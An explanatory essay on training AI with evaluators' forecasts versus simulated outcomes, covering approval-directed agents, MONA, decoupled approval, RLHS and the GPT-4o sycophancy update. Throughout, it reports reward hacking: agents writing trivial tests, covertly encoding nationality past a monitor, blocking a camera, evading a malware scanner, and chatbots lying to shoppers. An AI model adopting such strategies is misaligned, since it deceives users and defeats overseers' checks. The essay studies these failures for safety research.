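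The Midwesterners' answers also differ from those in the election study, where people predicted almost the same happiness whether they were asked about the result or about life in general. The Midwesterners expected a gap of 3.12 points in satisfaction with the climate, but only 0.57 points for life overall. If they had taken "life overall" to mean "climate", the two gaps should have been much closer.

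A weaker objection is that asking about a student at a university in another region could suggest that the region matters, so respondents may have looked for a difference to report. This could account for some of the 0.57 points, but it would not explain why both groups of students favoured California.

The overtime experiments are harder to criticise on these grounds, because participants chose how much to work rather than answering a question about feelings, which they might have misread.

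### Two questions about the sensor plan

If a developer asks, "Will this plan turn out well?", an evaluator who has just read about a large saving may instead answer the simpler question of whether the saving is good. Because the saving is good, a high score would be an accurate answer to that question. More precise wording could reduce the risk of this substitution.

| Wording | What the score measures | Correct score for the sensor plan |
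|---|---|---|
| "How good is this plan?" | Either the plan's main feature or its overall effect, depending on how the evaluator reads the question | +10 for the saving alone, or −2 for the whole plan |
| "Compared with keeping the inspections, how much better or worse off will the utility be over the next eleven years, counting every year equally?" | The evaluator's estimate of the plan's total value | −2 |

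The second wording specifies the alternative and the period, and asks evaluators to set aside any preference for earlier gains. Like the clarified exam question, it makes clear what the score should cover without reminding anyone of a particular background condition, in this case that pipes wear out.

A developer could give each wording to a random half of the evaluators. Suppose the average score was +9 with the first wording and +4 with the second. Since the plan is really worth −2, the apparent error would fall from 11 points to 6, and the 5-point difference would come from the wording. The remaining 6 points could come from a focusing illusion, but also from ignorance about pipes.

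The developer could also ask a third group to rate the saving alone. If their scores closely matched those for the whole plan under the first wording, both groups were probably answering the same question, as Levine's students seem to have done. An extreme focusing illusion could produce the same match, so the developer would still need to compare the two wordings.

Misreading the question is a bigger problem when people judge a plan than when they predict their feelings. Levine and colleagues argue that people's feelings about an event can be a better guide to a decision than their general mood. Parents who have lost a child may feel much as they did before on most days, but they still have good reason to keep their other children away from traffic. An accurate judgment of the utility's saving is not a good guide on its own, because the utility also has to pay for the worn pipes.

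A psychologist who finds that participants misread a question can conclude that their predictions were better than they seemed. But if a developer had already trained a reward model on the scores, the model would have learned to favour the sensor plan whether evaluators had misjudged it or misread the question. A misreading is much easier to fix than a misjudgement, though. In the exam study, two extra questions removed most of the error.

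## The case for training on evaluators' foresight

Clearer questions can remove some of the error in evaluators' scores, but probably not all of it. Some researchers would still rather train AI systems on people's forecasts than on results. They worry less about evaluators' mistakes than about what a capable system might learn to do if it were rewarded only for results that look good.

### An evaluator with time to think

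Paul Christiano set out an early version of the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014) as an alternative to AI systems that pursue their own goals. He imagines a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can assume that Hugh has far more time than any employer would pay for, as well as assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. In the most concrete version, Arthur predicts what Hugh would answer after a few hours of reflection. Christiano is wary of much longer periods because they might change what Hugh cares about.

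The condition assumes that with more time, Hugh would notice whatever matters. More time would probably help with the water utility's sensor plan, since an engineer who spent an afternoon on it might well think of corrosion. But an evaluator could also spend the afternoon checking the saving by going through crew wages, vehicle costs and sensor prices. Schkade and Kahneman do not attribute the focusing illusion to haste. Hugh would need to think broadly as well as at length, and the definition doesn't require that.

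Developers also have to collect their ratings from real people. A reward model trained on ten-minute judgments will predict ten-minute judgments, so developers need a further method to estimate what people would conclude after hours of thought.

Christiano also discusses how Hugh should use the rating scale. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh reward caution or give a disastrous crossing a very bad rating. If a collapse earned −200, the expected rating would be about −1 and Arthur would not cross. Hugh's ratings therefore have to reflect how bad each outcome is, and a focusing illusion distorts that judgment.

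### A formal definition of approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. An agent in state *s* asks a person about an action *a* and receives a number, δ(*s*, *a*). These numbers count as approval feedback if they follow the person's preferences. Whenever the person would rather the agent took action *a*₁ than action *a*₂,

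δ(*s*, *a*₁) > δ(*s*, *a*₂).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an approval-optimal policy chooses, in each state, the action with the highest expected approval. Evaluators already take long-term consequences into account when they rate an action, so the agent only has to maximise approval one step at a time.

The definition doesn't require the person's preferences to be wise. An evaluator who scores the sensor plan at +4 prefers it to carrying on as before, so the approval-optimal policy installs the sensors. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user knows the environment well enough for step-by-step approval to lead to the best long-run results, and their experiments used artificial approval signals that met this condition. We can therefore learn little from their results about evaluators who misjudge consequences.

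Decoupled approval is meant to prevent tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own feedback. For example, a personal assistant might learn to change its user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it carried out inflates all ratings by the same amount, the inflation is unrelated to which action the agent asked about, so it cancels out on average. In a simulated 3D world, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still did the task well.

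Decoupling would not cancel a focusing illusion. The proof holds only if the distortion is the same for every action the agent might ask about. An evaluator who counts the pipe losses at half their weight overvalues the sensor plan by 6 units but does not overvalue keeping the inspections.

### How MONA changes the objective

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on both proposals. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is easiest to understand as two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

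Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step *i* to choose the action that maximises its current reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

*r*ᵢ + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Under this objective, training can reinforce an action that looks unpromising but leads to a high reward many steps later, even if no person saw the connection. It can also reinforce an early action that makes later evaluations easier to fool.

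The first change is to drop every term after the current reward, leaving only *r*ᵢ. This is myopic optimisation, equivalent to setting γ to zero. It removes the agent's incentive to prepare a later trick, but also its incentive to prepare anything useful.

The second change puts some foresight back by adding approval:

*r*ᵢᴵ + *r*ᵢᴬ

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the approval, which the evaluator gives without seeing what the action leads to. Before deciding, the evaluator may ask the agent to explain itself and may take a long time.

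The table applies these objectives to the sensor plan. It treats the decision as a single step and the first year's saving as the immediate reward. Keeping the inspections has a score of 0, so the agent learns to propose the sensors whenever their score is positive.

| Training method | Score for the sensor plan | What the agent learns to propose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the wear measured each year | 10 − 12 = −2 | Inspections |
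| Ordinary, with the wear never measured | +10 | Sensors |
| Myopic, without approval | +10 | Sensors |
| MONA, with an accurate evaluator | 10 − 12 = −2 | Inspections |
| MONA, with an evaluator who gives the losses half their weight | 10 − 6 = +4 | Sensors |

With MONA, a plan's rating depends entirely on the evaluator's forecast. Ordinary training does better than MONA with a biased evaluator only if somebody measures the wear, and in this example nobody notices it as it happens.

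### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives that the two kinds of training create. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points represent rewards that the agent is trying to maximise. Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards.

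With ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, the agent doesn't maximise later rewards when it chooses an action, so it has an incentive to control only the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

This limits what training encourages, but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. An agent might stumble on the first half of a harmful strategy because that half happens to look good on its own. Looking further ahead also doesn't always bring higher rewards. In the team's example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because of such cases, they could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of bad strategies.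 They do consider finding a bad strategy by accident much less dangerous than searching for one.

The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval itself. The team acknowledges that an agent could still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. This matters for focusing illusions because a proposal's order and emphasis are part of what the rater sees.

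### Three environments and a replication

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, earning the high reward takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. They designed MONA to prevent the second kind, and compared it with ordinary training in three environments where ordinary training might produce it. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

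In the first environment, a language model received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another language model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The test-writing score counted for only a tenth as much as the score for the program. (The model was already good at such problems, so the team told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.)

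Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then simple programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests the team had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The team confirmed that both models had tried the trick during training, so MONA's success can't be explained by its model never finding it.

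In the second environment, the model made loan decisions and was not supposed to use a particular fact about the applicant. Ordinary training produced a model that used the fact anyway without alerting an automatic monitor. The MONA model reached roughly the best score a model could get without using the fact.

The third was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 points on every step. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which the camera would detect the box and end the episode. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. This did not require perfect foresight, although the agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was more accurate.

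The team also reports an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no bad behaviour for MONA to prevent.

These experiments support the theorem well but provide little evidence about human foresight. Language models or exact calculations supplied the approval, and the two language-model tasks lasted only two steps. The first task partly resembles a focusing illusion, since its evaluator considered whether the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. However, the trivial tests gained little or nothing from this neglect at the first step, whereas the sensor plan gains a great deal because the same proposal contains both the saving and the neglected wear.

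In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, analysed results that the original team had released for neural-network agents on the camera task. The agent with ordinary training hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This analysis confirms the published contrast, but it did not involve training the agents again.

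Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have been too incompetent to hack. Heath recommends testing evaluators whose errors are correlated, because they would more closely resemble people who have all focused on the same saving.

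### Why imperfect evaluators might be good enough

Farquhar and colleagues accept that evaluators may miss some dangers, but argue that an agent trained with MONA has no reason to take a step unless the step looks useful to the evaluator. They imagine a company that trains an agent to make money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can email ransomware, but a scanner catches the ransomware. With ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA it would not learn to do this, even if the evaluator had never thought about compression, because compressed code looks no better to the evaluator than uncompressed code.

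The agent also misses good ideas that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An evaluator who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. The team thinks this loss is acceptable once AI systems become much more capable than people, because a strategy nobody understands could as easily be disastrous as brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

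An agent can perform well even if its evaluators are mediocre. The team proves that if approval equals the true value of letting an expert take over after the current action, a MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. If approval is instead based on the best possible policy, the agent will find that policy.

The first of these results holds even if the expert plans poorly, but only if the approval accurately reflects where the expert's plan leads. A focusing illusion makes the approval inaccurate. Suppose the utility's expert would keep the inspections, for a value of 0. An agent trained on a score of +4 for the sensors installs them, for a value of −2, so the utility would have done better to copy the expert.

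### A neglected cost in a single step

The ransomware argument works because the agent needs a visible reason for each step. It gives no protection when the reason for a plan is visible but the evaluator overlooks or underrates a reason against it. The sensor plan is easy to understand, saves money, and can win approval in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve single-step reward hacking. Their examples include sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe, and a program that passes its tests by listing the expected answers.

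Their view that mistakes mostly reduce performance holds when the salient feature is a harm. The pipe-replacement programme would close the high street for a year but is worth +2 overall. If the evaluator gives the later benefits half their weight, it scores the programme at −10 + 6 = −4, and the agent learns not to propose it. The town misses a gain of 2 units but is no worse off than before. When the salient feature is a benefit, the same error leads to a plan that leaves the utility worse off.

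The size of this second kind of mistake has a limit. Suppose a plan has a visible benefit *B* and a neglected cost *C*, and the evaluator gives the cost a fraction *w* of its proper weight. The evaluator approves the plan if *B* − *wC* is above zero, meaning that *C* is less than *B*/*w*. The worst plan that can win approval therefore has a true value of about *B* − *B*/*w*. For a visible benefit of 10 units, this gives:

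| Weight given to the neglected cost | Largest cost that can win approval | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five-sixths | 12 | −2 |
| One-half | 20 | −10 |
| One-quarter | 40 | −30 |
| One-tenth | 100 | −90 |

The overtime experiment described earlier implied a weight of about one-half. At that weight, the worst plan an evaluator would approve leaves the utility with a net loss equal to the visible benefit, which is serious but not catastrophic if the benefit is modest. The risk is greater when the evaluator barely considers a cost, because the possible loss grows without limit as the weight approaches zero.

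This calculation gives some support to the team's advice that designers make each step small enough for evaluators to judge accurately, and too small to do unacceptable damage. If a plan's visible benefit is small, an evaluator would have to neglect a very large harm almost completely to rate the plan favorably.

But the losses from small steps add up. If the utility switches its ten districts to sensors one at a time, it loses 2 units on each and 20 in total. Every switch earns approval on its own, so this is not a multi-step hack by the team's definition, and MONA has no mechanism for preventing it. Dividing a plan into smaller steps could therefore limit the damage from each mistake but make the mistake easier to repeat.

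Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would act half-heartedly, and people would soon notice the problem. But a focusing illusion could lead an agent to carry out the sensor plan very competently, and the plan would look like a success for years.

*Approval directed agents* also considers that an agent might find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. Christiano suggests making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings, so the agent would not conduct one. That might stop an agent from deliberately exploiting a focusing illusion, but the agent could still propose the sensors because it expected Hugh to like the saving.

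### Ngo's objection

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind decoupled approval, doubted that the benefits of short-sighted training outweighed its drawbacks. Ngo first argued that it makes the evaluator's job much harder. The designers of a Go program can reward it for winning, and training will reinforce the moves that helped. If they had to approve each move in advance, they would need to be better than the program at judging moves. Similarly, a speech is easier to judge after seeing the audience's reaction than from a draft.

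Ngo accepts that this advantage shrinks for plans that take years or decades, because developers cannot wait that long to give feedback. They will need somebody's predictions whichever method they choose. For the sensor plan, they must therefore decide whose prediction to use and how to improve it.

The second complaint is that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. An agent may have to plan years ahead to work out which action a far-sighted evaluator will approve. Ngo backs this up with a formula. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*, let *s*′ be the state that follows, and let *a*′ be an action available there. Developers could convert approval into an ordinary reward:

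*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

Each reward is the approval for the current action minus the best approval available at the next step. When an agent adds up its rewards over time, the subtracted amount cancels the approval it earns by taking the best next action, leaving only the approval for the current one. A far-sighted agent maximising *R* and a short-sighted agent maximising *M* would therefore make the same choices. The conversion also preserves any errors in the approval, so both agents would install the sensors if the evaluator scored them at +4.

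The MONA experiments don't contradict this formula, because Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same feedback without converting it. The experiments do show that the choice of method can matter a great deal when developers use unconverted feedback. The team agrees with Ngo that the training doesn't guarantee how an agent will think, and that an agent with a strong enough character might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

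Ngo's third complaint is about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book. An evaluator who predicts it in enough detail could be persuaded by the imagined propaganda. If the predictions are too vague for that, Ngo thinks they will also be too vague to train an agent for demanding work such as building a rocket, where early choices of nuts and bolts matter months later.

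An evaluator with a focusing illusion might predict a plan's benefits in great detail but its drawbacks only vaguely. Such an evaluator could therefore train a competent agent and still approve the wrong plans.

The main reply to Ngo is that a small mistake in a reward can encourage extreme behaviour, because the agent will look for any route to a high total. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each move would not have approved the circling. Ngo answers that a person paying that much attention could also have corrected the reward.

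This exchange stems from a disagreement about how people judge actions. Ngo expects evaluators of capable agents to predict each action's consequences and then rate those, which would make approval only a less well-informed reward. Defenders of approval reply that people often judge by habits and rules. For example, most people don't add up the results before rejecting the idea of killing one patient to save five others with the organs.

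If that is right, some evaluators might avoid the focusing illusion without weighing anything. A utility could have a rule against ending inspections of equipment that wears out unseen, and an evaluator who applied it would reject the sensor plan however large the saving looked. But people form such rules from experience, and Ngo is concerned about agents that propose strategies nobody has tried before.

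## The case for showing evaluators the outcomes, and the reply to it

Developers could give evaluators some experience of an untried strategy by showing them how it turns out before asking for a score. Liang and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). The outcome is simulated, so nobody has to wait for it or live with the consequences.

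### How a simulated outcome changes the incentive

When people rate advice on the spot, they are partly rating their own prediction of where it will lead, and the advice helps to form that prediction. An AI system can therefore raise its score either by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic. In symbols, the two values that Liang and colleagues compare are:

foresight value = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the person's beliefs, *b*(*z*)

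hindsight value = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from a separate world model's beliefs, *P*(*w*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the utility the person can expect from that starting point. The state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the person does next. In the foresight value, it also determines which world the person imagines, and the AI's output can distort what they imagine. The world model's internal state, *w*, doesn't have to include the conversation.

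Suppose a customer insists on 8K resolution and none of the televisions has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them has 8K, the customer buys it. A suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, so a customer who is 95% sure of the claim expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The false answer therefore scores higher than the honest one in foresight (0.90 against 0) but lower in hindsight (−1 against 0).

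This can work even if the simulator makes mistakes. Those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight gets more reliable as it reaches further ahead. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

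where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. This limit shrinks slowly when later years count almost as much as earlier ones, and there is no limit at all when every year counts equally, as in the water utility's sensor plan.

### Three advice tasks

In each task, a customer chooses among three options, which might be refrigerators, Italian restaurants or data science courses. Every option has a price and eight features. The customer has to ask the chatbot about these, and the chatbot can look them up, although some are marked "not specified". The customer needs one particular feature and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

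The true utility is 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option without the required feature. For an option that has it, the true utility is the price of the cheapest such option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest such option was $800 gets 0.8.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the simulator and the judge. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfactory service. In the hindsight version, it was first shown whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

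The team checked this substitute for human judges by having 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the model's preference in every scenario, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote hides individual disagreement. The check also covered only shopping, so it doesn't show whether the model would make the same errors as people about consequences that last for years.

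Training on immediate feedback made customers happy but left them worse off. When the smaller Llama-2 chatbot was trained this way with reinforcement learning, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. When the team used the chatbot's own, much weaker model as the simulator, utility was still 0.12. Immediate satisfaction and utility also conflicted in the restaurant and course tasks.

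Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. A Llama-3 chatbot trained only on shopping scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information if it learned from hindsight, and 0.43 if it learned from immediate feedback. The untrained chatbot scored 0.44.

### Two hundred shoppers

The team then recruited 200 people to use the trained shopping chatbots, half with each version. Participants had a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

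| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (rate of returns) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People gave the chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was far more useful. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, which has a utility of 0.

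The news about the product explains the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 much better than the change of question does. The second rating asked about long-term satisfaction, which could account for some of the drop, as in the studies of election results and exam grades. But users of the other chatbot were asked the same two questions, and their ratings stayed almost the same.

The study doesn't tell us much about long-term consequences. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, and they were not spending their own money.

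### False belief or misplaced attention?

Most of the harm in these experiments seems to come from false beliefs. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its information didn't specify that television's resolution. In another, it claimed that all three televisions could play 3D films, although it didn't know whether the cheapest one could. A customer who believed these claims could have weighed everything correctly and still bought the wrong television.

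The tasks are also unlikely to cause a focusing illusion. The customer has one absolute requirement, and a product that lacks it is worth −1 however good the rest is, so nobody has to weigh a large early benefit against many small losses.

Liang and colleagues call the chatbots' behaviour a "positive illusion", which includes leaving out or playing down bad features as well as inventing good ones. Leaving things out is closer to a focusing illusion, but the published results don't separate the two. An experimenter could separate them by showing some participants the true list of features before their first rating. If that list lowered ratings as much as the outcome did, false beliefs would explain the drop.

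Whether hindsight would correct a focusing illusion depends on how the simulator reports the outcome. If it reports the sensor plan's results year by year, the evaluator no longer has to predict anything but still has to weigh one large gain against ten small losses. With the square-root weights used earlier, the plan scores +18.5, the same as it did in advance. If the simulator reports only the total of −2, the evaluator will reject the plan, but only because the simulator has already added up the gain and the losses.

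Hindsight can also fail to show evaluators what the alternative would have brought. In one of the team's failure cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that the only suitable model cost $950, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the more expensive model, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. During training, the judge had learned only about the product it bought, so the chatbot could hide a cheaper option without being penalized. Similarly, an evaluator who sees how the utility fares with sensors also needs to know how it would have fared with inspections.

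### AI judges that see what happened next

A more recent experiment involves something closer to an error of attention, though in AI models rather than people. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. They collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that still needed heating, cooling or cleaning.

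One of the models, JEV, gave a 63.8% probability to putting the mug down at once and only 14.6% to the actions needed first. When the researchers removed the placing from the goal, so that the task was only to heat the mug, the probability of the necessary actions rose to 77.6%. The model could identify the necessary step, but favored the easier goal of placing the mug when that was also part of the task. The engineer who would agree that pipes wear out, yet approves the sensor plan, makes a similar mistake.

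The models judged actions better when they were shown the outcome. When JEV was given only the events up to the right first action, it gave that action an average score of 0.41. When it was given the whole episode, the average was 0.59, and the other five models also gave higher scores. But these episodes had all ended in success, so the models might have scored every action in them higher, whether or not it was right.

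The wording of the question mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues showed JEV whole episodes and asked whether the task would succeed after each action. Actions that achieved part of the goal scored 0.63, and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58. When they asked whether the action had helped, the scores were 0.66 and 0.30. Knowing the result was therefore not enough for JEV to judge individual actions well.

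The team then trained a small language model using JEV's scores as well as rewards for completing tasks. The model completed 72.8% of the tasks when trained without the scores. It completed 82.9% when trained with hindsight scores for whether each action helped, but only 69.3% with hindsight scores for whether the task would succeed.

These results suggest that hindsight can correct some errors of attention if evaluators are asked the right question. But the conditions were favourable because the episodes were short and the simulation could check whether the mug was hot, whereas nobody checks the pipes in the sensor plan.

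### The GPT-4o update

Immediate ratings have also caused problems in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

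The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

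*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that ratings collected during a conversation train systems to win immediate approval and may miss later changes in users' judgments.

The episode supports part of the case for hindsight. Users' immediate reactions to the update were a poor guide to whether it was good for them, and training on those reactions probably made the update worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the causes. Users were also rating single replies, so the episode doesn't show how well people judge long-term plans.

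OpenAI's experience with the update even offers some support for relying on foresight. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had not seen any long-term outcomes either, but their judgment was better than the users' ratings.

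### Reward hacking returns

Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding an agent for outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking, though they don't deny that hindsight could reduce sycophancy. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with sycophancy and other single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving evaluators better tools.

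They tested this with their loan task. An agent first summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to lend from the summary alone. The team invented the applications so that cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. An agent that could covertly encode nationality in the summary would therefore earn more.

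MONA had prevented this when a language model scored each summary. The team then changed only where the approval came from. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, which made the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The team confirmed this by changing only the nationality on applications, which affected the results. The agent's training was still myopic, but the agent had learned to influence another model's decision.

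In one example from ordinary training, the summaries of two applicants differed subtly in tone, though both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary for a Welsh woman, who was labeled "accept" in the invented data, mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. The summary for an English woman, who was labeled "reject", warned that she had very little disposable income.

It is unclear how much this counts against RLHS. In shopping, the simulator checks whether the television has the feature the customer wanted, which is a good measure of success. In the loan task, the reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the designers didn't want, so the frozen model gave the agent more accurate feedback about the wrong goal. Nobody looked at the outcome and asked whether the bank had treated applicants fairly, although an evaluator who saw only that the decisions were correct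 might not have thought to ask.

RLHS prevents the chatbot's words from changing the simulator's view of the product, but the words still affect what the customer buys, as they must for the advice to be useful. The frozen loan model was in the customer's position, since it read the agent's text and acted on it. If the measure of success has a gap, an agent can learn to steer people toward choices that exploit it.

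The sensor plan has such a gap if the utility's reports cover money and bursts but not wear. Training on those reports would favour the plan, and could favour other plans that shift harm to places where nobody measures it.

Foresight feedback relies on the evaluator to predict what matters, while hindsight feedback relies on the outcome report to include it.

### Six ways to construct approval

There are several compromises between these positions. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the sensor plan.

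| Source of approval | Applied to the sensor plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts the result of taking the action and then finishing the task personally | "Could I run the utility well after this change?" | Rejects good plans that the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | "Will this help, with the agent in charge?" | The evaluator must see why the action is useful |
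| A more powerful predictor makes the forecast | A prediction market or research team estimates the plan's value | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The evaluator finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in reality | The evaluator runs a simulated utility for eleven years | The agent may nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent runs the simulated utility | The agent can exploit anything that the simulator includes |
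| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the final reward determines the approval | Everyone waits eleven years | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects approval based on the evaluator's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the best choice in many cases, and used it in its main experiments. People usually find it easier to judge a plan than to carry it out, so this method allows more plans than asking evaluators to imagine doing everything themselves.

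Handing the forecast to a prediction market would allow still more. But traders in a market on the loan task might notice the coded summaries and correctly predict a high reward, and they would have no reason to mention the code. The evaluator would see a favourable price and unknowingly approve a hack.

The test with the frozen loan model uses the fourth method, with the frozen model in place of the evaluator. That method is also the closest match for RLHS, because a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice and the result determines the rating.

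When the agent itself finishes the task in a simulator, the simulator's omissions offer some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit a real-world feature that the simulator lacks. For the sensor plan, a simulator without corrosion would keep the agent from learning tricks that involve corrosion, but it would also be dangerous, because it would show that the pipes were fine even if real ones would corrode.

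The ranking rests mostly on argument rather than test results. The loan test covers one method in one task, and the team leaves the full comparison to future work. Heath began that comparison with the camera task but has not yet tested approval based on simulated outcomes.

The ranking is also about reward hacking, and a ranking for focusing illusions might be nearly the reverse. The top two methods depend entirely on what the evaluator thinks of, while waiting eleven years and inspecting the pipes would show how much they had worn. A research team may be the best compromise for plans like this one. The team could model pipe wear without rewarding the agent for any real outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly allow approval to take that much effort. But this would work only if the evaluator chose a team that thought about wear.

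### Simulators with the same blind spots

Real outcomes arrive too late to help with many long-term plans, so developers would have to simulate them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term causes and effects, and suggest that future simulations adapt to the situation.

The results with a weaker simulator are encouraging, but the shopping simulator only had to determine whether a product had a feature that was already on a list. To simulate the sensor plan, somebody has to decide to include corrosion in the model. Whoever builds the simulator, whether developers or an AI system, may focus on savings and bursts and leave corrosion out for the same reason the evaluator overlooks it. The evaluator would then see a simulated success and feel more confident than before.

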